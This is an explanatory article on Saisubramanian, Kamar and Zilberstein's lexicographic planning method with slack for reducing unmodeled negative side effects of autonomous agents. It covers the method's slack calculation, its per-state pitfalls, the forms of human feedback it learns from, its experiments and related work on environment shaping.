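# Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's multi-objective method for mitigating negative side effects

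## The problem: a good plan from an incomplete model

In research on autonomous systems, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's action that occurs in addition to the intended effects and is missing from the agent's model of the world. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program. In 2020, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research proposed a method for reducing these effects after an agent is deployed. The agent learns from feedback how bad its side effects are, then makes a new plan to reduce them without worsening its performance on the assigned task by more than a fixed amount.

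Their running example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything it needs to do this, such as how each move changes its position and how long the move takes, but not what happens to a rug when a box slides over it. The fastest route crosses a rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein published the work in three stages. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020) sketched the method in a three-page extended abstract for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The full paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which accepted 591 of 5,147 submissions to its regular research track (IJCAI, 2021). The paper won a distinguished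 paper award, according to the publication list of Saisubramanian's lab at Oregon State University. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR), added formal definitions and a second approach, in which a person rearranges the agent's surroundings.

### How the robot plans

The robot's model is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions when outcomes are uncertain. It has a set of states (where the robot is and whether it is pushing the box) and a set of actions (the moves it can make). A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. This number can be negative. For example, if the aim is speed, each move can have a reward of −1 for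 the unit of time it takes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies, the planner computes the expected discounted reward of each one, also called its value:

Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) Vπ(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value of following a policy from state s is the reward for the next step plus the average value of the next state multiplied by a discount factor γ. The factor is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards and penalties count for less than immediate ones.

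Suppose the direct route takes 10 moves and a detour around the rug takes 14, with each move costing 1 and γ set to 0.95, as in the researchers' experiments. The direct route then has a value of −8.03 and the detour −10.25. The direct route would have the higher value however precious the rug was, because neither calculation includes the rug. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use the term "primary policy" for a policy that is best for the assigned task alone.

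### Why a correct task still leaves a dirty rug

A negative side effect is undesired, unmodeled and additional to what the robot was supposed to bring about. Dirt on the rug meets all three conditions. The time the robot spends pushing the box does not, because the model already includes it, and neither does the box's arrival, which is an intended effect.

In the JAIR article, Saisubramanian and colleagues formalize this. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, one possible record of what the agent did. A function N takes a trajectory and an environment and returns the probability that the side effect occurs. The environment matters because the same ten pushes do no harm in a house without a rug. The penalty is a separate function that also depends on the user's tolerance, so two households with identical rugs can agree on what the robot did but disagree about how much it matters.

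The researchers trace side effects to incomplete models, which they consider inevitable whether people write a model by hand or a machine learns it. Nobody can list every consequence of an action (the ramification problem) or every condition on which its success depends (the qualification problem). Designers also work with limited information. They do not know every building in which a robot will end up, and a development team from a different culture than the users may fail to anticipate what those users mind.

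*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* pairs the agent's model with a fuller model of the world, and assumes that a policy that is best for the task in the first is also best for the task in the second. The designers therefore gave the robot the right goal, since the user does want the box moved quickly and the direct route is the quickest. But the user also wants a clean rug, and nobody specified that. Modeling the task better would not help, because a more accurate estimate of pushing times would only confirm the route over the rug.

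### Which side effects the method covers

Side effects vary a good deal. Saisubramanian, in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a set of talk slides, sorts them by seven properties, including how severe they are, whether anyone can reverse them and whether the agent can observe them. The method for learning from feedback covers side effects that meet four conditions:

- They are undesirable but not safety-critical. A dirty rug qualifies; an injury does not.
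- They are deterministic, meaning that certain actions in certain states always produce them. The IJCAI paper adds that the method extends to effects that occur only sometimes, by using the average penalty.
- They are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action and show at once. A floor that scratches only after the tenth crossing would fall outside.
- They do not stop the agent from finishing its task.

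The agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects. It may not perceive them, and may receive only a penalty signal from a person or a simulator. To learn from such signals, its state description must include features that correlate with the harm. The robot can learn that pushing a box through certain positions is bad because its position is part of its state. If the state also includes the type of surface, the robot can apply what it learned to rugs it has never crossed. So the model omits the harm but includes enough detail for the agent to distinguish harmful situations from harmless ones.

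The researchers also assume that neither the agent's model nor the world changes over time. If someone moves the rug to the other side of the room, a robot that knows only positions will keep avoiding the bare floor where the rug was and will push its box over the rug in its new place.

The method handles both avoidable and unavoidable side effects. A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task without ever causing it, as when the rug covers only part of the floor and there is a way around it. The dirt counts as avoidable however long the detour is, although, as the researchers remark, a user might prefer to put up with some dirt if the detour is very long.

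The definition also requires the policy to be harmless on every trajectory it can produce. If a passage is so narrow that the box sometimes slips sideways onto the rug, dirtying the rug counts as unavoidable, even if the robot never aims for it.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives a clear example of an unavoidable side effect, in which a rug covers the entire floor. Every route crosses the rug, so the robot can at best choose the least harmful one. The side effect is unavoidable only for an agent acting alone in the room as it is. A person could still remove the rug or cover it with a protective sheet, and the 2021 paper develops this idea into a separate method.

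### Why not rewrite the reward?

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein have two objections to changing the reward function to subtract points for crossing the rug. The change may corrupt the part of the reward that describes the task, which designers have already tuned. It would also probably force the operator to take the system out of service until someone had tested the new policy exhaustively. For a self-driving car, whose developers have already checked at length that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, that is a lot of disruption just to splash fewer puddles. In the JAIR article, Saisubramanian and colleagues accept a suspension where a side effect is safety-critical, because the danger justifies it.

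Their alternative leaves the original reward unchanged and adds a second objective with its own penalty function for side effects. The planner prioritizes the task and gives up only a limited amount of task reward to reduce side effects. Keeping the two objectives separate makes the trade-off easier for users to see and control. It also avoids having to convert the robot's time and the cost of cleaning a rug into a common unit, which combining them into one number would require.

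This protects the task reward, but the agent still computes a new policy and acts on it, and a cautious operator may want to test that policy too. In the IJCAI paper, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein present learning without suspending operation as a key advantage of the method. But a year later, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein grouped the 2020 method with others that update an agent's model or policy, and listed as a drawback of the group that extensive revisions would likely require suspension and a full evaluation. The limit on lost task reward partly addresses this concern, because it keeps the new route from being much slower than the old one. It doesn't protect against harm that neither objective measures, such as breaking a vase on the detour.

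### What users said they would accept

The design assumes that people will tolerate some mild harm and some delay. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein used two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test whether people will tolerate mild harm. One survey described a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other described a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes, giving its passengers a bumpy ride, and brakes hard at stop signs.

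The researchers recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire on their English and their familiarity with AI, then invited 300 of them. All 300 were over 30, because earlier research suggested that older participants are less likely to click through carelessly. The researchers discarded incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute. Saisubramanian's talk slides list 183 valid responses for each domain, but the published analysis covers 180 and is the source of the percentages here.

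| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% (water on the wall) | 87.8% (bumpy ride); 57.2% (hard braking) |
| Average tolerance score, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may suffer if the effects continue | 34.4% | 42.8% |

For the car, tolerance is 30 percentage points lower for hard braking than for bumps, though neither is dangerous as described. This supports penalizing side effects differently rather than treating all those short of a safety hazard as equally acceptable. The answers on trust suggest that many people would forgive a mild fault in a machine that later corrects it, and the method is designed to allow roughly this kind of correction.

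The evidence is thinner for the second half, slower performance. The survey asked whether people would accept somewhat worse task performance, such as a longer route. Saisubramanian reports that they were "generally willing", and more so for the car, presumably because human drivers also go out of their way to avoid a rough road. The slides don't give a percentage or say how long the detour was. The planner needs an exact limit on the loss, and a designer couldn't tell from this result whether to set it at two minutes or twenty.

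Stated willingness may also overstate what people would do. In the survey, 74.5 percent of respondents were willing to lay a protective sheet to guard against the household robot's side effects. Of those, 64.4 percent said they would pay $10 for the sheet if the manufacturer did not supply it, or just under half of the whole sample. That is a large drop for a price that was small and still hypothetical. Respondents also had no long experience of the side effects they were judging, such as a wet wall or a jerking car.

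The respondents were also judging harm to themselves, whether to their own wall or their own ride. In the driving problem that Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use to test their method, the worst side effect is a car splashing a pedestrian as it speeds through a puddle. A passenger's tolerance is poor evidence of what the pedestrian would accept.

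## Task first, side effects second: the planning model and its slack

Adding the side-effects objective to the robot's MDP produces what *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* calls the augmented MDP. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay as they were. The new parts are:

- a second reward function, R₂, which holds the penalty for side effects, alongside the original task reward R₁
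- a strict order, written o₁ ≻ o₂, that ranks the task (o₁) above the reduction of side effects (o₂)
- a slack, δ ≥ 0, which is the largest loss in expected task reward that the planner may accept to reduce side effects.

A lexicographic MDP has several reward functions in a fixed order of priority. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With a slack of zero, the planner compares side effects only between policies that are equally good for the task, so a robot would cross the rug to save a single move. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) considered a strict order too rigid for this reason and added slack in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*.

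With two objectives, the planner has to solve this problem:

minimize the expected side-effect penalty of π, subject to V₁*(s₀) − V₁π(s₀) ≤ δ

Here s₀ is the starting state, V₁* is the best achievable task value and V₁π is the task value of policy π. The slack is an absolute amount in the units of the task, such as minutes. "Task first" is only partly true, because the planner will give up as much task value as the slack allows to reduce side effects.

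### Why not a weighted sum?

The usual alternative to ordering the objectives is a weighted sum, also called scalarization, in which the planner minimizes the task cost plus w times the side-effect penalty. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein prefer an order because the task has priority, the two objectives are measured in different units, and weights are hard to tune. In the JAIR article, Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a weighted sum may not guarantee any level of task performance.

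An example with two corridors shows why the guarantee matters. A robot can push its box through either corridor but can't turn around inside one. The short corridor takes 10 moves, and the fifth and sixth cross a rug, each incurring a penalty of 10. The clean corridor has no rug but takes 14 moves. The move cost and discount factor are the same as before, so the discounted task costs are again 8.03 and 10.25. The discounted penalty in the short corridor is 10 × (0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵), or 15.88.

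With a weighted sum, the robot takes the clean corridor whenever w is above about 0.14, because the detour adds 2.22 to the discounted cost and avoids a penalty of 15.88. Suppose a designer sets w to 1, and it works well in this building. In the next building, the clean corridor takes 40 moves, four times as many as the short route. Its discounted cost is 17.43, which is 9.40 more than the short route's. The robot still takes it, because the increase is less than the penalty it avoids. With a slack of 2.5, the robot would take the clean corridor in the first building and cross the rug in the second.

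Some compromises are also out of reach of any weight. Wray and colleagues proved that a lexicographic MDP can have an optimal policy that no weighted sum singles out, although their proof uses an order that changes from state to state. The same can happen with a fixed order if the planner has to settle on one route. Imagine three routes:

| Route | Task loss | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
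| B | 2 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

A slack of 2 selects B. No weight w selects B, because B beats A only if w is above 0.25 and beats C only if w is below 0.083. Many users would accept the one extra unit to get C, so skipping B, as the weighted sum does, is not obviously wrong. Ordering the objectives enforces a limit, which is useful only if the user has one.

Speed is a weak reason to choose weights over an ordering. Wray and colleagues found that, on road maps of ten cities, their ordered planner took about 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as a weighted one on the same kind of processor.

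The other two advantages are real but limited. Separate objectives remove the need to weigh minutes against dirt, but R₂ still puts every side effect on one scale. If a robot can both dirty a rug and wet a wall, someone has to decide how many wet walls are as bad as one dirty rug. The planner also still needs tuning. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (2025) describes weighted sums as highly sensitive to the choice of weights, but a planner with slack is sensitive to δ, and Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that choosing δ well requires a deep understanding of the trade-off. Still, a user can picture a two-minute delay more easily than a weight of 0.14.

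### Estimating the slack

The researchers provide an algorithm that computes the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid side effects altogether:

1. Set δ to infinity.
2. Solve the original model for the task alone and record the value from the starting state.
3. Disable every action in every state where it causes a side effect.
4. If the agent can still complete the task, solve the model again with the remaining actions. Set δ to the absolute difference between the two values.
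5. Return δ.

For the two corridors, the first solution has a cost of 8.03. Step 3 disables pushing the box over the rug, which closes the short corridor. The second solution has a cost of 10.25, so the algorithm returns a slack of 2.22. Without the clean corridor, the robot could not finish and the algorithm would return infinity.

The result is the minimum slack because a policy that never causes a side effect can use only the actions left after step 3, and the second solution is the best such policy. This requires the planner to solve both models exactly. With an approximate solver, the slack may not be the minimum.

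The algorithm also needs information about which actions do harm, so it can run only after the agent has learned about its side effects. Errors in what the agent has learned can make the slack wrong. If the robot has wrongly learned that the clean corridor contains a rug, it gets an infinite slack, which sets no usable limit. If it has failed to learn about the rug in the short corridor, it gets a slack of zero and keeps dirtying the rug.

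When the algorithm returns a slack that is infinite or larger than the user will tolerate, the user has to supply one instead. For their experiments with unavoidable side effects, the researchers used 15 percent of the expected task cost, because the slack the algorithm computed for avoidable side effects was mostly within that limit. The two-corridor robot needs 28 percent, so with a slack of 15 percent it would still cross the rug.

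Too much slack is also a problem. If the robot wanders forever, its total cost is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which adds up to only 20. That is 11.97 more than the cost of the short corridor, so a slack of 12 would allow the robot to never deliver the box.

Even the correct minimum slack can be a poor trade-off, because the algorithm looks for zero harm and ignores how much slack it takes to remove the last of it. Suppose there were a third corridor of 11 moves, in which the box brushes the fringe of a rug on the fifth move for a penalty of 1. Compared with the short corridor, this one would need only 0.60 of slack and would remove about 95 percent of the discounted penalty. The algorithm would still return 2.22, and the planner would use the other 1.62 to take the clean corridor and remove the remaining 0.81 of penalty.

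Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this. In their example, a slack of half the optimal task value avoids all harm, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. They note that the extra slack may not be worth it. They suggest showing users the solutions for a range of slacks and letting them choose, which would reveal the 11-move corridor.

### Why a limit on each action can be too strict

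The slack applies to the whole plan, but an MDP planner chooses actions state by state. Wray and colleagues bridge the gap with a second, smaller allowance, the per-state slack η. The planner first solves for the task. Q₁(s, a) is the task value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for the task. The planner keeps only the actions that come close to the best one:

A₂(s) = {a : maxₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}, with η = (1 − γ)δ

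It then minimizes side effects using only the actions in A₂(s).

The factor (1 − γ) comes from a worst case in which the agent uses up its whole allowance at every step. The first action loses at most η compared with the best available. The second also loses at most η, but discounting shrinks this to γη, and the third loses at most γ²η. The total loss is therefore at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

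Setting η to (1 − γ)δ makes this total exactly δ. The proof is sound, so the agent can't lose more than δ overall, however it uses its allowance.

In the two-corridor example, however, the rule excludes the plan that the slack was meant to allow. With δ = 2.22 and γ = 0.95, the per-state limit η is 0.11. The robot makes only one real choice, at the entrance, and choosing the clean corridor there loses the full 2.22, which is 20 times the limit. The planner therefore removes the clean corridor and sends the robot over the rug. The limit is this low because it leaves most of the slack for losses at later states, but in this example there are none.

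To allow the clean corridor, η would have to be 2.22, which makes δ about 44. But the robot's total cost can't exceed 20 even if it never arrives, so limiting its loss to 44 rules nothing out. If the robot could turn around in the corridor, entering it would be a smaller commitment and the required δ would fall to about 23, which is still above 20. These figures are derived from the published formulas, and the researchers don't report them.

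The rule is just as strict in the driving problem from the IJCAI paper, where each move has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Slowing down for a puddle immediately loses at least 1, so the rule would forbid it unless δ were at least 20. With a smaller δ, the car could still steer around a puddle if another route was about as fast.

It's unclear whether this affected the experiments. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein give η = (1 − γ)δ in the background section of the IJCAI paper, but they don't say whether their solver applied the slack to each state or to the whole plan. They describe the solver only as a lexicographic variant of LAO*, a search algorithm that avoids examining states irrelevant to a good plan.

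Wray and colleagues note that users can relax the bound in practice. Setting η equal to δ would allow the clean corridor, which loses exactly 2.22. But this gives up the general guarantee, since a robot facing many such choices could lose up to 20 times δ.

A looser limit can also send the agent into an endless loop. Suppose the robot can turn around and η is 1.2, enough to let it enter the clean corridor. After one move, it can deliver the box in 13 more moves by continuing, or in 11 by going back and taking the short corridor. Both actions pass the per-state test, and the robot can follow either with a harmless one. If the planner breaks the tie using the task values from its first pass, it sends the robot back, because those values are based on crossing the rug next. At the entrance, the planner rejects the rug and sends the robot into the clean corridor again. The robot goes back and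 forth forever and never delivers the box.

Researchers have found similar failures in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. In some related methods, an objective stops counting once it reaches a set threshold. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents using existing methods can fail to reach the goal, among other problems. It proposes fixes that improve performance in many cases, and a different algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

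### Applying the slack to the whole plan

In 2015, before the side-effects work, Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed that the per-state rule can produce solutions arbitrarily worse than the best policy, according to Miura, Wray and Zilberstein in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022). Pineda and his coauthors also found an exact method, which treats the problem as a series of constrained MDPs, each with one objective to optimize and fixed limits on the others.

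For two objectives, the series has two steps. The planner first solves for the task alone, which gives 8.03 in the corridor example. It then adds the slack to get a budget of 10.25 and minimizes side effects within that budget, which the clean corridor meets exactly. The method doesn't limit how much of the budget the robot uses in any one state.

The planner can solve the second step by linear programming, which optimizes a sum under limits that are also sums. Its variables are the expected number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. Except at the start and the goal, the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The total task cost is a sum over the same variables, so the budget adds only one inequality.

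The best policy under a budget may need to randomize. Miura and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The first has a task cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the second has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, the best plan is to take the second route with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected secondary cost to 0.7. A planner that can't randomize must take the first route, with a secondary cost of 1.

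The same applies to the rug if a user sets the slack at 1.11, half of what the clean corridor needs. A robot with a fixed route has to cross the rug every time. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss halves the expected dirt and stays within the slack on average. It loses nothing on about half its trips and 2.22 on the others, because the slack limits the average delay and not the worst one. This might frustrate a user who asked for a delay of at most 1.11.

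Planning is harder when the policy cannot choose actions at random. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the problems grow. Miura and colleagues still see a use for deterministic policies where people need to understand what the agent will do.

Miura and colleagues compared exact solutions with those from the per-state rule. On a search-and-rescue problem, small changes in the per-state slack caused sudden jumps in both objectives, whereas the exact solutions gave a finer balance. The team also sped up the exact method by examining only the states that a good plan might visit. On one simulated racetrack, this cut planning time from 362 seconds to 23 and the number of states from 74,636 to 3,766. On another track, it was slower than plain linear programming (379 seconds against 58) until the team gave it better initial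 cost estimates.

They also proved that if some policy is certain to reach the goal, and failing to reach it has infinite task cost, then an optimal policy exists that is certain to reach it. This deals with the robot that never delivers its box. Their model has a goal and no discounting, so a robot that wanders forever runs up an infinite task cost, which exceeds any finite slack. The fixed limit in an ordinary constrained MDP doesn't offer the same assurance, because a designer may set it below what any policy can achieve. Slack avoids this problem because it is measured from the best achievable task cost.

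### Which objective should come first?

The method puts the agent's task ahead of avoiding side effects, but it leaves out safety-critical side effects. In the JAIR article, Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that including them may require the agent to put safety ahead of its task.

If the order were reversed, with side effects first and no slack, the robot would take the clean corridor whether it was 14 moves long or 400. If every route crossed a rug, it would leave the box where it was, since that would do the least harm. That is the right choice if the box might crush someone's foot, but it would make the robot of little use in a carpeted house.

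The order of objectives can also depend on the situation. Wray and colleagues' original model allows this, and they tested it on a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. When the driver is alert, the planner puts travel time first, with a slack of 10 seconds that it can use to favor roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it puts fatigue first, even if the route is longer. A similar rule could put speed first on an empty street and avoiding splashes first near pedestrians.

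This flexibility complicates planning, because the value of a plan in one set of states depends on what the agent will do in the others, where the priorities may be different. The proof by Wray and colleagues that their algorithm converges therefore needs an extra assumption, roughly that the values in one set of states converge first and then stay fixed. The augmented MDP uses the same order of priorities in every state, so it doesn't need this assumption.

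A more basic question is when anyone's preferences call for a strict order. Standard expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner showed that without this assumption, utility is a list of numbers in order of priority instead of a single number. The 2025 paper *Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends his result to MDPs and identifies a condition under which no single reward function can represent a person's preferences.

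Let A be a fast delivery, B a slow one and C a fast one that crushes a foot. Continuity implies that some tiny chance of a crushed foot is worth the time saved. Someone who rejects that at any probability has a strict order, with safety first. People with the opposite order, who would refuse a one-second delay however much dirt it kept off the rug, are much harder to find. Most people would trade some time for some dirt, and a weighted sum represents that kind of preference. The case for putting the task first is therefore mainly practical, because doing so protects a tested system and gives its users a limit they can understand.

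Slack makes the order more reasonable, but it also turns the side-effects problem into a constrained MDP whenever δ is above zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that optimal policies under a lexicographic order keep many desirable properties of those for a single reward, while optimal policies in constrained MDPs do not. For example, with slack the robot sometimes needs to choose at random whether to enter a corridor, which it never needs to do with a strict order or a single reward.

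## Learning the penalty from feedback, and what the experiments found

The planner needs a side-effect penalty for every action in every state, and at first the agent has none. In the JAIR article, Saisubramanian and colleagues fill the gap in three steps:

1. The agent collects examples of harmful and harmless actions, either from a person or by trying actions out.
2. A learning algorithm uses these examples to predict a penalty for every state and action, including those the agent has never encountered.
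3. The agent adds the predicted penalties to its model as R₂ and makes a new plan within the slack.

For the second step, the researchers use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts situations with simple questions, such as whether the robot is pushing the box and whether it is on a rug. They chose the forest's settings by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on two thirds of the examples and measuring its error on the remaining third. They note that other regression methods would also work.

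### What each kind of feedback records

The examples depend on how the agent gets its feedback. Only two of the methods below give it exact penalties. The others indicate which actions are acceptable, and the agent records a penalty of 0 for those and a fixed penalty k for the rest. In the experiments, k was the largest penalty in the problem.

| Feedback | What the agent gets | What it records |
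|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for an action in a randomly chosen state | That penalty |
| Strict approval | A yes or no to a randomly chosen action, with a no for any harm | 0 for yes, k for no |
| Lenient approval | The same, but with a no only for severe harm | 0 for yes, k for no |
| Corrections | A person watches it carry out its primary policy, stops it before harmful actions and names a better one | 0 for the better action and for any action the person lets pass; k for all other actions in a state where the person stepped in |
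| Demonstrations | A few complete runs of the task by a person | 0 where the person did what the agent had planned; k for the agent's planned action where they differ |
| Exploration | A penalty signal after each action it tries | That penalty |

Random queries produce the least distorted data, because they sample the whole state space evenly and return exact penalties, but they are also the hardest for people to answer. Few users could say whether a wet wall deserves a penalty of 5 or 6, especially in a situation picked at random. Approval is easier to give, although people may still struggle to judge a single move without seeing where the robot is going. It also loses information. Strict approval gives a splash on an empty street the same penalty as a splash on a pedestrian, while lenient approval doesn't penalize the splash on the empty street.

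Corrections can make the agent too cautious. If a person stops the robot in front of a rug and tells it to go left, the robot also records going right and going back as harmful, though both may be fine. Corrections also require someone to watch the robot constantly.

Demonstrations don't require supervision, but they can be misleading. Suppose a person pushes the box through the clean corridor, while the robot had planned to use the short one. The person's actions differ from the robot's plan only at the entrance, so the robot records a penalty for entering the short corridor. It learns nothing about the rug inside, because the person never went there. Since the floor at the entrance is bare, the example links the penalty to pushing a box over bare floor.

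Exploration needs no human supervision. At each step, the agent either follows its primary policy or tries a random action. The researchers tested random-action rates of 0.1 (conservative), 0.5 (moderate) and 0.9 (radical). Where trying harmful actions would be dangerous, as with a car, the agent can explore in a simulator, but a designer then has to specify the simulator's penalties and may get them wrong. The states an agent visits in one run are also close together, so the examples are less varied than random ones.

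### The test problems

The researchers tested the method on two simulated problems, each with five maps of 15 × 15 cells. In the box-pushing problem, pushing the box over one type of surface does mild harm and carries a penalty of 5, while pushing it over another does severe harm and carries a penalty of 10. In the driving problem, going fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby.

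For box pushing, the random forest used the surface type and whether the robot was pushing the box. For driving, it used the car's speed and whether a puddle or pedestrian was nearby. Because it did not use the agent's position, what the agent learned could carry over to new maps. In their 2020 extended abstract, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe training the car's penalty model on one grid size and generating the five test maps by randomly changing the start, goal, puddles and pedestrians.

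The experiments include two baselines at opposite extremes. The "Oracle" agent knows every penalty in advance and avoids harm wherever it can, while the "No queries" agent learns nothing and follows its primary policy. The researchers averaged each result over 100 trials of planning and execution.

These are easy learning problems. For each action, the forest has to distinguish only six kinds of situation in box pushing and eight in driving. The largest budget for human feedback was 7,000 queries, or about 31 for each cell of the grid.

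### Which feedback worked best

When the side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to the person naming an acceptable action each time. The overcaution described above probably did little damage, because a robot on an open floor usually has another harmless route. But fewer samples don't necessarily mean less effort, since a person may have to watch a long stretch of harmless driving to make one correction, whereas an approval takes a single answer.

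Random queries and strict approval both reduced harm substantially within 500 samples. Strict approval can do well here despite ignoring severity, because an agent that can avoid all harm only needs to know which actions are harmful. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm.

Demonstrations worked better than no feedback, but adding more did not always reduce the harm. The agent saw too few examples of harmful actions and had no information about places the demonstrator avoided. Sometimes the demonstrated route also exceeded the allowed slack, so the agent could not have followed it.

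All three rates of exploration worked about equally well. The agents mostly visited states near their original route, and the researchers suggest that this was often sufficient because those are the states that matter for the task. The efficiency of exploration and human feedback is hard to compare because the researchers counted exploration in whole runs and feedback in single queries.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein also varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the amount their algorithm had computed was needed to avoid all harm. These tests used 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 runs for exploration. Harm tended to fall as the slack rose, while the cost of the task changed little. This suggests that avoiding side effects added little to the task's cost on these maps, but it doesn't show how the method behaves when a route that avoids them is much longer.

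### When some harm is unavoidable

To test unavoidable side effects, the researchers used only box pushing and arranged the surfaces so that every route did some harm. They left out driving because a car can always avoid splashing by slowing down. They set the slack at 15 percent of the expected task cost.

Most kinds of feedback worked about as well as before, but strict approval got worse. With strict approval, the robot records a penalty of 10 for every harmful cell, whether the harm is mild or severe. Suppose one route crosses three mildly harmful cells and another crosses two severely harmful ones. Ignoring discounting, the true penalties are 15 and 20, but the robot records 30 and 20, so it chooses the more harmful route. With lenient approval, which is worse for avoiding all harm, it would record 0 and 20 and choose correctly.

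Demonstrations, which had been the weak method before, matched the other methods here. Corrections also performed well. When every action does harm, the person names the least harmful one, which gives the agent some information about severity even though it never receives a numerical score.

### Can the planner use what the agent learned?

Accurate penalties are useful only if the planner can act on them, and a later paper by some of the same researchers casts doubt on whether it can. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the 2020 method, using the rule η = (1 − γ)δ to divide the slack among states.

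In their simplest test, a robot on a grid of four or eight cells could protect the rug by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5. The slack was also 5, which was enough to allow wrapping over the plan as a whole. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the per-state limit was only 0.05, so the planner ruled out wrapping and the robot dirtied the rug, even when the planner had a perfect model of the harm.

The result was the same on 15 × 15 grids with slacks of 15, 20 and 25 percent. With a perfect model of the harm, the robot still dirtied the rug in about 97 percent of runs, and the car drove fast through a puddle in every run. Both did about as badly as agents that had learned nothing. When Srivastava and colleagues applied the slack to the whole plan instead, the car did harm in 0.05 percent of runs. The robot did no harm with a slack of 20 or 25 percent, but the planner found no solution at 15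 percent.

This is hard to reconcile with the success that Saisubramanian and colleagues report. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. The 2023 robot incurred the full cost of wrapping at once, and the higher discount factor made the per-state limit five times tighter for the same slack. The measures also differ. The 2023 figures count any run with harm as a failure, while the earlier ones average the penalty, so an agent that crossed one rug cell instead of five would score much better on the earlier measure. The earlier solver may also have applied the slack differently. Whatever the explanation, the 2020 and 2022 results are good evidence that the agent can learn the penalties, but weaker evidence that a planner using the per-state rule will avoid the harm.

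### When the agent's state leaves out the cause

In the main experiments, the agent's state included the surface type, the puddles and the pedestrians, although its task required none of these. A designer who had not thought about rugs would have had little reason to include the surface type, so the tests gave the agent an advantage it might lack when side effects are unforeseen, which is the situation the method was made for.

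Saisubramanian and colleagues also trained the box-pushing model only on whether the robot was pushing the box, and the driving model only on the car's speed. Performance got worse whether the agent learned from human feedback or from exploration, because it received conflicting signals for situations it could not tell apart.

Suppose the robot has sampled pushes equally often on clean, mildly harmful and severely harmful surfaces. The average penalty is 5, so the forest predicts 5 for every push. The predicted penalty is then 50 for a 10-move route over a rug and 70 for a clean 14-move detour, so the learned penalty favors the route over the rug. Similarly, the car can learn that driving fast is somewhat bad, but not where, and may use its slack to slow down on dry roads.

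A state can also leave out what the agent has already done, which matters when harm builds up, as with the floor that scratches only after the tenth crossing. Srivastava and colleagues handle this with a finite-state controller, a small network of nodes that serves as memory. The controller moves between nodes as the agent acts, so its current node can record, for example, roughly how many puddles the car has driven through. The planner then considers both the node and the agent's ordinary state.

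In their box-pushing test, harm was mild if the robot dirtied up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. A controller with eight nodes, trained on 75 runs, correctly classified about 91 percent of 305 new runs. With this controller and a slack of at least 20 percent, the robot avoided both kinds of harm. Someone must specify which high-level features the controller can observe, so the method handles a model that lacks memory better than one that omits a relevant feature, such as the rug.

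### Changing the room instead of the robot

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's separate method, environment shaping, works even if the robot can't represent the rug. The robot plans for its task alone and shows a person some sample runs. The person estimates the harm and picks the change to the room that has the greatest benefit, meaning the reduction in harm minus the cost of the change. The robot then plans again in the new room. They repeat this until the harm is tolerable or no remaining change is worth making.

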